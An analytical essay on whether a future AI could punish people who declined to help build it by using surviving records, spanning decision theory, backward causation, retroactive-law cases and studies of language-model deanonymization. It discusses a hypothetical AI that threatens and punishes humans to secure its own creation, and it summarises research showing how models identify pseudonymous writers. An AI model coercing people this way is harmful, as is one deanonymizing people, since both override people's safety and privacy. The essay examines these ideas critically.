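# Could a future AI punish people from historical records, and would that need backward causation?

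## The basilisk scenario and its record-based version

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, decision theory and the future of AI. The name refers to a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. It stuck because, if Roko was right, just reading the argument put a person in danger.

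Many readers object that this reasoning depends on time travel, because the AI does not exist yet and, once it does, nobody can go back and help it. Some people answer that the AI would not need to act on the past. It could use old records, such as donation lists, emails and forum posts, to find out who helped, and then punish anyone still alive who did not. However, records supply only part of what the original argument requires.

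### What Roko argued

Roko was writing about charitable giving. LessWrong users worried about existential risks (human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) and about how much a person should give to reduce them. Roko imagined a good outcome in which AI surpasses human ability, acts in humanity's interest, and a single system ends up in charge. He wrote, in a sentence quoted in IFLScience's popular account, that this system "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action that one may later not want to carry out.

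Roko imagined that the AI would punish people out of benevolence. A good and powerful AI would save many lives, so it would do more good if it arrived sooner and with greater certainty. People who expect to be punished for withholding money will give more. An AI that people can predict will punish them is therefore more likely to come about than one that forgives, and the suffering of a few donors is small compared with the good of saving everyone else. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but he thought a utilitarian calculation could favor it. He also expected the AI to single out people who had thought about the argument, because they could best model the AI's reasoning and a threat can only influence someone who anticipates it.

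Later retellings usually soften the offense to not helping, but in Roko's wording, a donor who gave half of his spare income to the cause is as liable to punishment as someone who gave nothing.

They also tend to get his conclusion backward. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed that a safe AI should act on "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Roko believed that an AI built this way might resort to threats, so he wanted a different plan. When another user objected that threats of torture were more likely to turn a mob against the AI's builders than to raise money for them, Roko agreed and wrote "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Bensinger says people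 confuse a conditional with an argument. "If we build this AI, it will punish those who did not pay" can be a reason to pay, but it can equally be a reason not to build the AI.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic from the forum for about five years. The ban drew far more attention than the post had. The text survived, and Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper in the journal *Implicit Religion*, cites a copy on RationalWiki, a wiki run by skeptics. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version correct, but feared that somebody might fix its flaws and saw no good in spreading it in the meantime. He objects that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past, and that no human knows enough about such an AI for its threat to work. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him putting the probability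 that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at about zero, and calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

Bensinger reports that most other users also rejected the argument promptly. His account is a participant's report, not a survey, and Roko did mention one person who had nightmares over the idea. Still, journalists who described a terrified community inferred the terror from the ban, without identifying users who believed the argument.

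### Newcomb's problem and two ways of deciding

Roko drew on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, to explain how a threat from an AI that does not exist could work. The dispute is easiest to see in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960.

A woman with a strong record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday she predicted your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Suppose she is right 99 times in 100, both for people who take only the opaque box and for people who take both.

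Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing you do now changes what the predictor did yesterday. If *p* is the probability that the million is already in the opaque box, taking that box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a follower of CDT takes both.

People who reason this way mostly find the opaque box empty. They average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, while people who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Policy-based decision theories start from this difference. They include functional decision theory, updateless decision theory and the older timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed and Roko relied on. A follower of such a theory chooses a general rule of conduct, taking into account the effects of other people predicting it. The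 best rule here is "take only the opaque box", because the predictor usually fills the box for people who follow it. With these sums, taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and CDT remains the more popular view among decision theorists. But both camps agree that your choice does not affect the prediction she made yesterday. The two match because both result from the sort of person you already were when she studied you. Writers on the basilisk use the term "acausal influence" for this kind of dependence, in which two agents' choices are correlated although neither causes the other.

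The basilisk scenario puts an AI in place of the person choosing between boxes and a human in place of the predictor. Suppose Alice lives today and somehow has the complete source code of Bob, a program that will run in the future. If she reads there that Bob will hurt her unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to leave it, even though Bob does not exist yet. If Bob follows CDT, she can see that he will not punish her, because her decision will already be in the past when he runs, and punishing her would use up resources and gain him nothing. If he follows a policy-based theory, he may treat her foresight as a reason to be the kind of program that punishes. Roko's argument therefore requires an AI that reasons in the second way and a human who can predict its behavior as Alice does.

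A CDT agent would have a motive to turn itself into an AI that does well in puzzles like Newcomb's, but only in those that begin after it rewrites itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this limit with a case called retro blackmail, in which a researcher has access to the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can then base the prediction on what the system was before it had any chance to change. Human decisions about whether to fund an AI also began in that AI's past.

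Policy-based theories can favor refusing blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent named Fiona, who follows that theory and receives a blackmail letter. When she considers refusing, she imagines a world in which followers of her theory always refuse, and in that world the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never written. She therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, and a blackmailer who understands this leaves her alone. Anyone who uses these theories to explain why the AI would threaten people has to allow that they may also give people a reason to ignore the threat.

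### Why the story acquired a time machine

Popular accounts often describe the AI as acting on the past. The clearest example is a short story discussed in *E64. "The Machine"*, a podcast episode from After Dinner Conversation. The story takes the form of a letter, whose writer claims that the AI will master time travel and go back to punish those who failed to help. The hosts call it a pretty clear version of Roko's basilisk, but Roko's AI does not travel through time, and it does any punishing after it comes into existence.

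Other accounts use misleading wording. RationalWiki describes the AI as "reaching back" into its past, and *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blog post, describes it as blackmailing people from the future. A reader could take either phrase as a claim about physics. IFLScience writes that the AI may "retroactively punish" people, which is accurate if it means only that the punishment comes after the omission.

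Newcomb's problem may be one source of the confusion. An article on the basilisk in The Conversation describes the predictor as somebody with a time machine or a supercomputer, as if either would do, but the two create different problems. A predictor with a time machine could watch you choose, then travel back a day and fill the box accordingly. Your choice would then cause the contents of the box, so a follower of CDT would happily take one box and there would be no puzzle. A predictor with a supercomputer has only the previous day's evidence about you, and this is the case that divides decision theorists. Roko's argument requires only this second kind of prediction, though it requires humans to do the predicting.

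### Punishing copies and punishing people

None of this settles how the AI gets hold of anyone. Two answers are in circulation.

In the simulation version, the AI punishes simulated copies of people. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), on the site Freethought Blogs, describes this as a threat to clone you and torture your clone. The writer Tom Chivers refers to a perfect copy of your mind in a passage quoted in the *Matrix reference* post. This version lets the AI target people who died long before it existed.

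In the record-based version, the AI identifies people from surviving records and punishes those it can still reach. Defector's popular article *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) comes close to this version. It describes an AI that punishes people who foresaw it and refused to help, or their descendants, and it doesn't mention simulations. Including descendants is an odd addition, because they made no choice that a threat against them could have influenced. At most, the threat might have led an ancestor to give money for their sake.

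| | Simulation version | Record-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI punishes | Computed copies of people who held back | The people themselves, while they live |
| What it must know | What a person knew and did, and enough about that person's mind to build a copy | What a person knew and did, and which living individual the records describe |
| What it must compute | A working mind, for as long as the punishment lasts | Searches through documents and comparisons between them |
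| Why someone today might care | Concern for the copy, or a suspicion of being the copy | Ordinary fear of suffering later in life |

The record-based version requires much less advanced technology. Tax offices and credit agencies already do the kind of matching needed to link a name on a donor list to a living person, whereas nobody knows how to rebuild a mind, let alone from the traces a dead person leaves behind. This version also avoids the philosophical dispute over whether harming a copy of a person harms the original. However, the AI could punish only people who are still alive, which puts a time limit on the threat. An AI that arrives in two hundred years would be too late to punish any of today's donors.

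The two versions can overlap. In a later, more elaborate definition of the basilisk, one LessWrong user ranks the ways the AI might search for victims. At the low level, it examines the physical world, perhaps scanning the internet for evidence of people who thought about the AI and defied it. At the middle level, it simulates roughly average human minds thinking the relevant thoughts, using data about real people to calibrate them. At the high level, it simulates whole classes of people, or even aliens, who might be in a similar position. Whichever method it uses, the AI then simulates the beings it has "found" and tortures the simulations.

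The low-level AI in this ranking uses records to find culprits, but it still punishes copies. Finding culprits and punishing them are separate steps, and the record-based version keeps the scan of the internet but changes the punishment. Records matter only to an AI that looks for individuals. An AI that simulates an average mind identifies nobody, so it cannot spare a particular donor for her generosity.

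### Three questions that the scenario runs together

Whether the AI could find out who helped depends on what evidence survives, how reliable it is, and what should count as help. Whether it could punish people depends on its power and their lifespans. The dispute between CDT and the policy-based theories matters for a third question, whether the AI would have a reason to punish them.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Police may have a complete file on a man who died last year, a suspect in custody but no evidence against him, or both a suspect and evidence for an offense too old and minor for any prosecutor to pursue. People who answer the time-travel objection by pointing to records have shown, at most, that the AI could assemble the file and, if the person is still alive, make the arrest.

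Records also carry information only forward in time. An AI in 2050 could read bank records from 2026 to learn whether a person gave money. But the threat can affect her decision only if she knows in 2026 what the AI will do in 2050. She has no record of that to read, and even a perfect archive of the past would not provide one. She is in Alice's position, but without the source code.

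## Retrospective punishment, retroactive law and backward causation

"Retroactive punishment" can mean that a punishment comes after the offense, that the rule against the offense was made afterward, or that the punishment affects the offense from the future. Only the third would need anything like time travel. The other two account for much of what makes the basilisk sound strange, and both occur in ordinary life.

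Retrospective punishment is punishment for an earlier act or omission. Nearly all punishment is retrospective. For example, a court may fine a driver in June for speeding in May, under a rule that was already in force in May. The fine does not affect how fast the driver went in May.

A retroactive law applies to acts that took place before it was made. It need not involve punishment. For example, a parliament that cuts a tax in June and backdates the cut to January has made a retroactive law, and the taxpayers get money back.

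In backward causation, a cause occurs later than its effect. Some physicists have proposed that measuring a particle influences the state it was in before the measurement. If they are right, later events affect earlier ones without any rule or penalty.

A legislature could declare that something people did last year was a crime and jail them for it. That would be retrospective punishment under a retroactive law, and most people would call it unjust. But the causation would still run forward, from last year's act to this year's arrest.

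### From a refusal to a punishment

Suppose Clara is forty in 2026 and has read about the basilisk. She gets an email asking her to support a project to build the AI.

| Date | Event | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Clara replies that she will not give | Her budget and her opinion of the project |
| The same day | Her mail provider stores the reply | Her sending it |
| 2050 | Engineers switch on the AI | Decades of work and other people's money |
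| 2051 | The AI finds the reply and matches it to a living woman of 65 | The surviving copy and the AI's search |
| 2052 | The AI punishes her | What it read, and its rule about people who refused |

Every cause in this table comes before its effect. One way to check is to remove an event and see what else would disappear. If Clara had given money, there would have been no refusal to store, and the AI would have had no reason to punish her. If a power failure destroyed the AI early in 2052, Clara would still have refused in March 2026 and her email would still be on the server, so her refusal does not depend on the punishment.

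This check resembles the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which an effect would not have happened without its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001, last revised October 2025) points out that a later cause could never pass this test, because the usual way of imagining that an event did not happen keeps everything before it the same. The power failure therefore shows only that the story makes complete sense without backward causation, not that backward causation is impossible.

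The story involves backward causation only if the punishment in 2052 itself affects what people do in 2026. It would be incoherent for the punishment to make Clara herself give, because there would then be no refusal to punish. Most philosophers who defend backward causation agree that changing the past is impossible, but they distinguish this from influencing it, which would mean helping to make it what it in fact was. Since the past includes Clara's refusal, her punishment could at most have influenced somebody else. For example, her suffering in 2052 would be the reason her neighbor gave money in 2026.

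A similar-sounding claim, that the expectation of future punishment can change what someone does now, needs no backward causation. The neighbor reads about the basilisk in 2025, comes to expect punishment, and donates in 2026 out of fear. The blog post and the fear it produced both come before the donation. They would have had the same effect if nobody had ever built the AI, just as a driver brakes for a speed camera whose housing is empty.

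The two claims are easy to confuse because "the punishment made him pay" can express either. The ambiguity matters little for human punishment, because people have seen others go to prison, and those past punishments help cause present fear. But nobody has seen the AI punish anyone. If the neighbor's expectation depends on what the AI will actually do, the link must be acausal influence, which works through his ability to predict the AI's actions.

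### The bilking argument

David Hume defined a cause as coming before its effect, which made backward causation a contradiction. Philosophers began to argue about it seriously only in the 1950s. In 1956 Max Black published what became known as the bilking argument, from "bilk", an old word for "cheat".

Black imagined that Houdini predicts how a coin will land before anyone tosses it, and is nearly always right. Black argued that the later toss could not cause the earlier prediction. Once Houdini has spoken, someone can interfere by not tossing the coin or by placing it with the other side up. The prediction would then have happened without the toss that supposedly caused it. If nobody ever manages to interfere, the toss is not independent of the prediction, and Black concluded that it could not be the prediction's cause in that case either.

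The same argument applies to the claim that the basilisk's punishments in 2052 caused donations in 2026. After the donations have been made, people could shut down the AI in 2051. The donations would still have been made, but the punishments would never happen and so could not have caused them.

The Stanford entry gives two main replies. The first is that interfering on a single occasion only shows that the supposed cause was absent then. A gardener who turns off the sprinkler may find the lawn wet anyway because it rained, but this does not show that sprinklers never wet lawns. The second is that if a later event really causes an earlier one, every attempt to prevent the later event will fail. That sounds absurd for coins, but less so for processes that people cannot control.

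Neither reply helps the basilisk argument much. If fear led the donors to give in the cases where the punishments never happened, fear is also enough to explain the donations in the cases where nobody unplugs the AI. The second reply would require, implausibly, that once people had given money in 2026, nobody could switch the AI off and the AI could not decide against punishing people.

### Dummett's praying father and dancing chief

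Michael Dummett thought that the usual reasons for calling backward causation absurd were too quick. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett 1964) describes a father who hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago and that a few people survived. He prays that his son was not among the drowned. Dummett reads this as asking God to have saved the boy at the time, rather than to undo a death. The request makes sense if God knew beforehand that the prayer was coming.

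Dummett noticed that the same rationale could apply between people if one person could know in advance what another was going to do. Someone could then do a thing so that another person would already have known about it and acted on that knowledge. He did not pursue the idea, but it is very close to Roko's, in which the AI punishes so that people will have seen the punishment coming. The difference is that God foresees the father's prayer, whereas Clara foresees the AI's punishment.

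An obvious objection to the prayer is that the son has either drowned or not, so praying is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett compares this with an argument popular in London during the bombing, that a bomb will either kill you or it won't, so there is no point in going to the shelter. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion. You may survive because you went to the shelter. Dummett argues that the objection to the prayer contains the same mistake, so saying "it has already happened" does not settle the matter.

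His main example is a chief who believes that his dancing makes the young men of his tribe brave. They travel for two days, hunt lions for two days, and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days, even though the hunt is over after the fourth. His evidence is that an earlier chief stopped after four days, with disastrous results, and that on two occasions when illness made the present chief stop early, the young men turned out to have behaved badly.

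Dummett proposes a test in which the chief is asked to dance after observers report that the young men were cowards. If he dances and the report stands, his dancing did not ensure their bravery. If he finds that his legs won't move, it looks as though the young men's conduct controls his dancing. But a snake may instead bite him just before he starts, or he may dance and learn later that someone had bribed the observers to lie. If enough of the bad reports turn out to be false, he can go on believing in the dance, and he will start to treat his intention to dance as a reason to doubt the observers.

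According to Dummett, the chief can be forced to give up at least one of three beliefs:

- His dancing goes together with earlier bravery.
- He can dance or not, as he chooses.
- He can find out whether the young men were brave, whatever he intends to do.

Most people would keep believing they can find out what happened, but Dummett could think of no argument that would compel anyone to keep that belief.

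### An AI that trusts its archive

The record-based version depends on this belief. Regardless of what it plans to do to Clara, the AI can read her email and learn that she refused. It is in the same position as the chief after he has heard the observers and decided that they are honest. Before anyone challenged him, the chief already saw no point in dancing at that stage.

If the AI nevertheless thought that punishing people made it more likely that they had helped, it would have to count its intention to punish Clara as evidence that she had given money and that the email was a forgery. The more firmly it resolved to punish her, the more reason it would have to think her innocent. Trying to influence Clara's neighbor instead would raise the same problem, because the AI has his bank records too.

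So if Dummett is right, an AI that can settle from its archive who helped doesn't need backward causation, and it also can't believe that punishing people will bring it about that they helped. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, accepts that people could intelligibly act to bring about the past, but argues that they need not be ignorant of how it turned out. On his view, a complete archive would not by itself rule out the attempt. The AI would still need some reason to think that punishing and earlier helping go together. The chief had years of hunts as evidence, while the first AI of its kind would have no earlier cases.

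Philosophers have not settled whether backward causation is possible. Its defenders generally have to accept that future events are as real as past ones, because something that does not exist cannot cause anything. They need not also believe in time travel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately because it involves a causal loop.

In physics, the best-known candidates for backward causation come from quantum mechanics. In an experiment that Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues published in 2000, one photon of a linked pair reached its detector eight nanoseconds before the other, and its behavior seemed to depend on how the experimenters would detect its partner. David Ellerman has argued that interpreting the experiment as backward causation rests on a fallacy, and ordinary quantum mechanics predicts the same results. Philippe Eberhard and Ronald Ross proved that, if quantum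 mechanics is correct, nobody can use quantum effects to break the normal order of cause and effect, though their theorem leaves open some forms of backward causation. Even a physicist who believes in those forms has no way to send a threat back in time.

### The secretary at Stutthof

Human courts have long punished people on the evidence of old records, and this requires no backward causation. The closest match to Clara's timeline is the case of Irmgard Furchner, who was 18 when she became a shorthand typist at the Stutthof concentration camp in June 1943. She worked there until April 1945. In December 2022 the regional court in Itzehoe convicted her of being an accessory to 10,505 murders and five attempted murders. It gave her a suspended two-year sentence under juvenile law because of her age at the time of the crimes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dismissed her appeal in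 August 2024, when she was 99.

The evidence established where she had worked, for how long and for whom. She was the only typist in the commandant's headquarters, and the letters that ordered poison gas and arranged transports to Auschwitz went through that office. LG Itzehoe (2022), the trial court's judgment, even cites the reference a bank gave her in May 1943 and notes that she later lied to a hospital about where she had worked during the war.

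But the court could not tell which of the incriminating documents she had typed. The papers had no initials or filing notes to identify the typist, according to the appeal ruling, BGH's *Beihilfe zur systematischen Ermordung der europäischen Juden durch Verwaltungstätigkeit in einem Konzentrationslager* (2024). The trial judges inferred that she had handled most of the official correspondence. They also found that she had encouraged the killers simply by being a reliable subordinate. The Federal Court of Justice's *Conviction of a Former Civilian Employee at Stutthof Concentration Camp final* (2024), an English summary of the ruling, says it therefore didn't matter that somebody else might have typed particular letters.

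The indictment covered 11,430 cases, including 300 shootings in a special execution room, but the court did not hold her responsible for those shootings. It also could not establish how she had come to take the job.

The authorities had known for most of her life that she worked at Stutthof. Investigators had questioned her as a witness in 1954, 1964 and 1982, but nobody prosecuted her for her work there until decades later.

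Murder was already a crime in 1943, so the court did not need a new offense. But in 1979, long after the killings, West Germany abolished the time limit for prosecuting murder, which allowed later trials without changing what counted as murder.

The Federal Court's summary bases the conviction on what Furchner did and knew, and does not mention deterrence. Others valued the case partly for acknowledging and documenting the crimes. *Die Grenzen der „Neutralität“* (2024), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, called the ruling an important contribution to recognizing the wrong done to the victims. Before the appeal hearing, the judges allowed a sound recording under a rule meant for scholarly and historical purposes. None of these aims requires the punishment to change anything that happened at Stutthof.

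### The Stasi files

After East Germany collapsed, a law of December 1991 let people read the files that its secret police, the Stasi, had kept on them. It also let public employers check whether their staff had worked for the Stasi as officers or informers. The law's stated purposes included helping people understand how the Stasi had affected their lives, protecting their privacy, and supporting a historical, political and legal reckoning with the Stasi.

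A Stasi file could show that an officer had registered a man as an informer, and sometimes it contained the man's signed pledge or reports, but it didn't always show whether the officer had exaggerated his usefulness or what pressure the officer had applied. Stasi staff also destroyed many papers during the regime's last months, so a search that found nothing did not prove that a person had never informed.

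The usual penalty was the loss of a public job. The 1990 treaty on German unification allowed employers to dismiss people for past Stasi work if keeping them on would be unreasonable. The rule came after the conduct it covered, so it was retroactive in the everyday sense. However, the strict ban on retroactive law applies to criminal punishment, and German law treated dismissal as a judgment about fitness for the job.

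### The leaders of East Germany

That ban was the central issue for Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz, three former leaders of East Germany. After unification, German courts sentenced them to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison for the deaths of people who had tried to cross the border. They complained that their acts had not been crimes at the time. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, only law can define a crime and set its penalty, and people must be able to foresee what will make them liable. Courts also may not impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offense. The Council of Europe's *No punishment without law* describes a man in Spain who won his case in 2009 because his sentence was harsher than the law originally provided for his offense.

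The documentary evidence against the three men was good. In Krenz's case, the trial court traced a chain of orders from meetings he had attended, through the military command, to the guards who fired. But the records could not show how many people had died at the border, because East Germany had kept the incidents secret. Prosecutors counted 264 deaths and a private working group counted 938.

The leaders pointed out that nobody had prosecuted them in East Germany, and that its border law had allowed guards to shoot to prevent serious crimes. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) unanimously rejected their complaint. East Germany's criminal code prohibited murder, and its border law required guards to preserve life where possible. The victims were unarmed, though some had carried ladders. The leaders' own secret orders had made shooting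 them routine. The German courts had applied West German law only where it was more lenient.

The disagreement is about what counted as East German law. If the published statutes were the law, killing these people was already a crime. But if the law was what the state actually ordered and rewarded, the courts punished the leaders under a standard that did not apply at the time. The European judges held that a practice that so flagrantly violated the right to life could not count as law. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had acknowledged the difficulty more openly, calling the ban on retroactive criminal law absolute but then holding that it had to give way to justice in this wholly exceptional situation.

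On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights also upheld a border guard's conviction in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001). One judge expressed misgivings in a separate opinion, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, noting that the guard, unlike the leaders, bore no responsibility for the gap between East Germany's laws and its practice.

The leaders' convictions followed a 1990 request by East Germany's first freely elected parliament to prosecute the old regime's injustices. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that aim as legitimate and referred to a state's duty to protect life through laws that deter killing. Such deterrence can protect people in the future, but it could not help Chris Gueffroy, a 20-year-old whom a guard shot dead at the Berlin Wall in February 1989.

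### Whether the AI would be applying a retroactive law

Furchner and the East German leaders had helped to kill people, which was already a crime. But no law in 2026 requires Clara to fund an AI, so if the AI decides in 2050 that her refusal to donate was an offense, it applies a retroactive rule, one made after the act.

The test under Article 7 is whether Clara could have learned from the law itself which acts would make her liable. A defender of the basilisk might say she had fair warning because she had read the argument, but the argument was only a stranger's guess about what a future machine might punish. It also isn't clear how much she was supposed to give, since Roko's demand was far larger than the one in most retellings.

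This objection is about whether the punishment would be just, which Roko never claimed. It would not stop an AI powerful enough to ignore human courts. But the reason for the ban matters even to an AI with no interest in justice. The Federal Constitutional Court explained that people can adjust their conduct to avoid punishment only if the law already defines what is punishable. People today cannot do this with the AI's rule, because it does not exist until 2050.

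## What surviving records could show about who did what

Before the AI can punish Clara for the email she sent in 2026, a copy of that email has to survive until 2051. The AI then has to find it, connect the address to a living woman, and understand the message as a refusal. If any of these steps fails, Clara goes unpunished or the AI punishes someone else.

### How much survives

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found that 38 percent of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. According to The Independent's *The internet is disappearing, study says*, the researchers sampled almost a million pages from 2013 to 2023 and could not reach a quarter of them. Most of the missing pages had been on sites that were still running. About a fifth of tweets disappeared within months.

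If pages kept disappearing at the rate of the 2013 group, about 30 percent would still load after the 25 years that Clara's email has to last. That estimate is probably a little pessimistic, because losses seem to be heaviest at the start. Bailey, in a short post on the study (*Pew Research Center*), reports that 8 percent of pages from 2023 were already gone when the researchers checked in October of that year.

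However, the study measured whether pages still load at their old addresses, not whether any copy exists. The researchers took their sample from Common Crawl, a service that archives parts of the internet, so every page they counted as lost had been archived at least once. A forum post that its author deleted in 2014 may still exist in a research data set. The study also did not cover pages that no crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) ever reached.

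The largest public collection of old web pages is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive. In 2025 the Archive announced that it had archived more than a trillion pages since 1996 (*One Trillion Web Pages Archived*, 2025). In a presentation, its infrastructure manager put the current rate at 800 million pages a day and mentioned 22,000 disks in data centers around San Francisco Bay (Edwards, 2026).

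Copies matter because owners can lose records by accident. In 2019 MySpace, once the largest social network, deleted about 50 million songs by 14 million artists while moving its servers, according to ARY News' *The Internet Archive just saved its one trillionth webpage* (2026). Musicians who had kept their own files lost nothing permanently, but no later search will find a song whose only copy was on MySpace.

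### Public, commercial and private records

The Wayback Machine has growing gaps. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) counted 382 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers, up from 241 in January. Part of the rise came from the reporters checking more sites and looking for more crawlers. Publishers worry that AI companies will use the Archive to get their articles without paying, although none had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened.

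Losing local newspapers would hardly hinder an AI looking for people who refused to fund it. The loss of forums would be a bigger problem because people argue about the basilisk there. The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* lists Reddit among the sites that block the Archive.

Blocking the Internet Archive usually changes who can read a record, at least at first. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) notes that publishers are generally willing to let ProQuest and LexisNexis, which sell access to old news, index the same articles. The Guardian lets the Archive's crawlers in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. An AI with money or legal authority could presumably read all of these articles. Permanent loss comes later, when a publisher goes bankrupt or botches a move to new software and nobody else has a copy.

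Clara's email was never on the public web, and neither were her bank statements or the project's list of donors, which would best show whether she gave money. Public posts mostly show what people wanted others to think. An AI that read only public pages would tend to spare someone who praised an AI project every week but never gave it money, and to suspect someone who donated for years without telling anyone.

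A future AI would need power to get private records, since somebody would have to hand them over or fail to protect them. It would also need luck for the records to survive that long, because companies close, customers delete their accounts, and banks often discard old files once the law allows it.

### Connecting accounts to people

Many people who discuss the basilisk online use pseudonyms. Until recently these protected them fairly well, because identifying the person behind an account took a skilled investigator many hours. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made this much easier.

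In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether a language model with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost one to four dollars.

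The system's recall, the share of findable people it correctly identified, was 67 percent. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90 percent (226 out of 251). A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when it is very confident, but this lowers its recall.

In a larger test, the same researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system found 45 percent of the matches when set so that 99 percent of its answers were right. An older method, famous for identifying people from anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. That method needs structured data such as film ratings, whereas a language model can use ordinary prose.

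More candidates make the task harder, but not dramatically. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. If the trend continued in a straight line, recall would be about 27 percent with 100 million candidates, but that pool is more than a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested, so the figure is little better than a guess.

People who publicly link their accounts are also not trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may identify a smaller share of people who are. They also found that this share depends heavily on how much a person has written. When they tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with the same users' comments in specialized ones, they succeeded for 3 percent of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48 percent of those who had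 mentioned ten or more.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix data to test AI agents. In the version with the least information, the agents identified 79 percent of people, compared with 56 percent for an older matching method. In some of their other tests, the agents identified people without being asked to.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web search or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55 percent of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The model also found the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments.

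The model did this by recognizing people whose other writing it had probably seen in training. On Reddit, it named the writer of 69 percent of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by users with none. Deleting old posts does not stop existing models from recognizing a writer, because they have already learned from those posts. Having an AI write the text hides the writer better. The models could name the reviewer for only 1 to 4 percent of the public peer reviews that a detection program labeled as AI-generated. If Clara had asked a chatbot to write her refusal, the text would have been much harder to trace to her by style.

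Not every language model can do this. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested smaller open models that received a list of author labels but no samples of the authors' writing. The most accurate model chose correctly 43 percent of the time with three candidates and 8 percent with fifteen. Random guessing would be correct 33 and 7 percent of the time.

Even a correct name may not identify one person. If two women called Clara Jones live in the same city, the AI could attach one woman's refusal to the other's file. Marriages and changes of address make such mistakes more likely. A few extra facts usually help. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender single out 87 percent of Americans. But a forum post rarely includes a birth date. A wrong link can also spread to every database that copies it.

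### Forgeries, jokes and silence

A model that can recognize a person's style can also copy it. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked the same model who had written them. For 45 percent of the 166 users whom it said it knew and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one fake to the intended target. This shows that matching style is weak evidence once anyone can imitate it, though the model was judging its own imitations, and a person or a more careful system might not be fooled.

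Someone who hated Clara could forge a refusal in her name. Clara would have a stronger motive to forge evidence that she had helped, because inventing a few enthusiastic posts is much easier than giving away her savings. Independent copies with reliable dates offer some protection. If the Wayback Machine saved a page in 2026, a forger in 2049 can't easily add a post to that copy. The copy wouldn't expose a post that Clara faked in 2026, though, because its date would be genuine.

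False details can also mislead a search. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The best systems named the right person in about 48 percent of them. Everyone in the study had put personal information online, so this is not an estimate for the general population. In 143 of the interviews that at least one system had solved, replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent.

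Some of the systems detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept their original answer, which was correct in this experiment. In an investigation of Clara, the same habit could lead the AI to discount evidence that it had the wrong woman. Wen and Li also found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the system settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong person in 82 percent of cases.

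Jokes can be hard to interpret even when it is clear who wrote them. Suppose a man replies to a post about the basilisk with "Take my savings, great machine." He may be mocking the idea, or he may be a nervous believer hiding behind a joke. If he has written hundreds of other comments, the AI could probably tell from those which he meant. If he wrote nothing else on the subject, it would have to judge from five words without hearing his tone of voice. Sincere statements are also limited evidence, because someone who wrote in March that she would never donate may have changed her mind in June.

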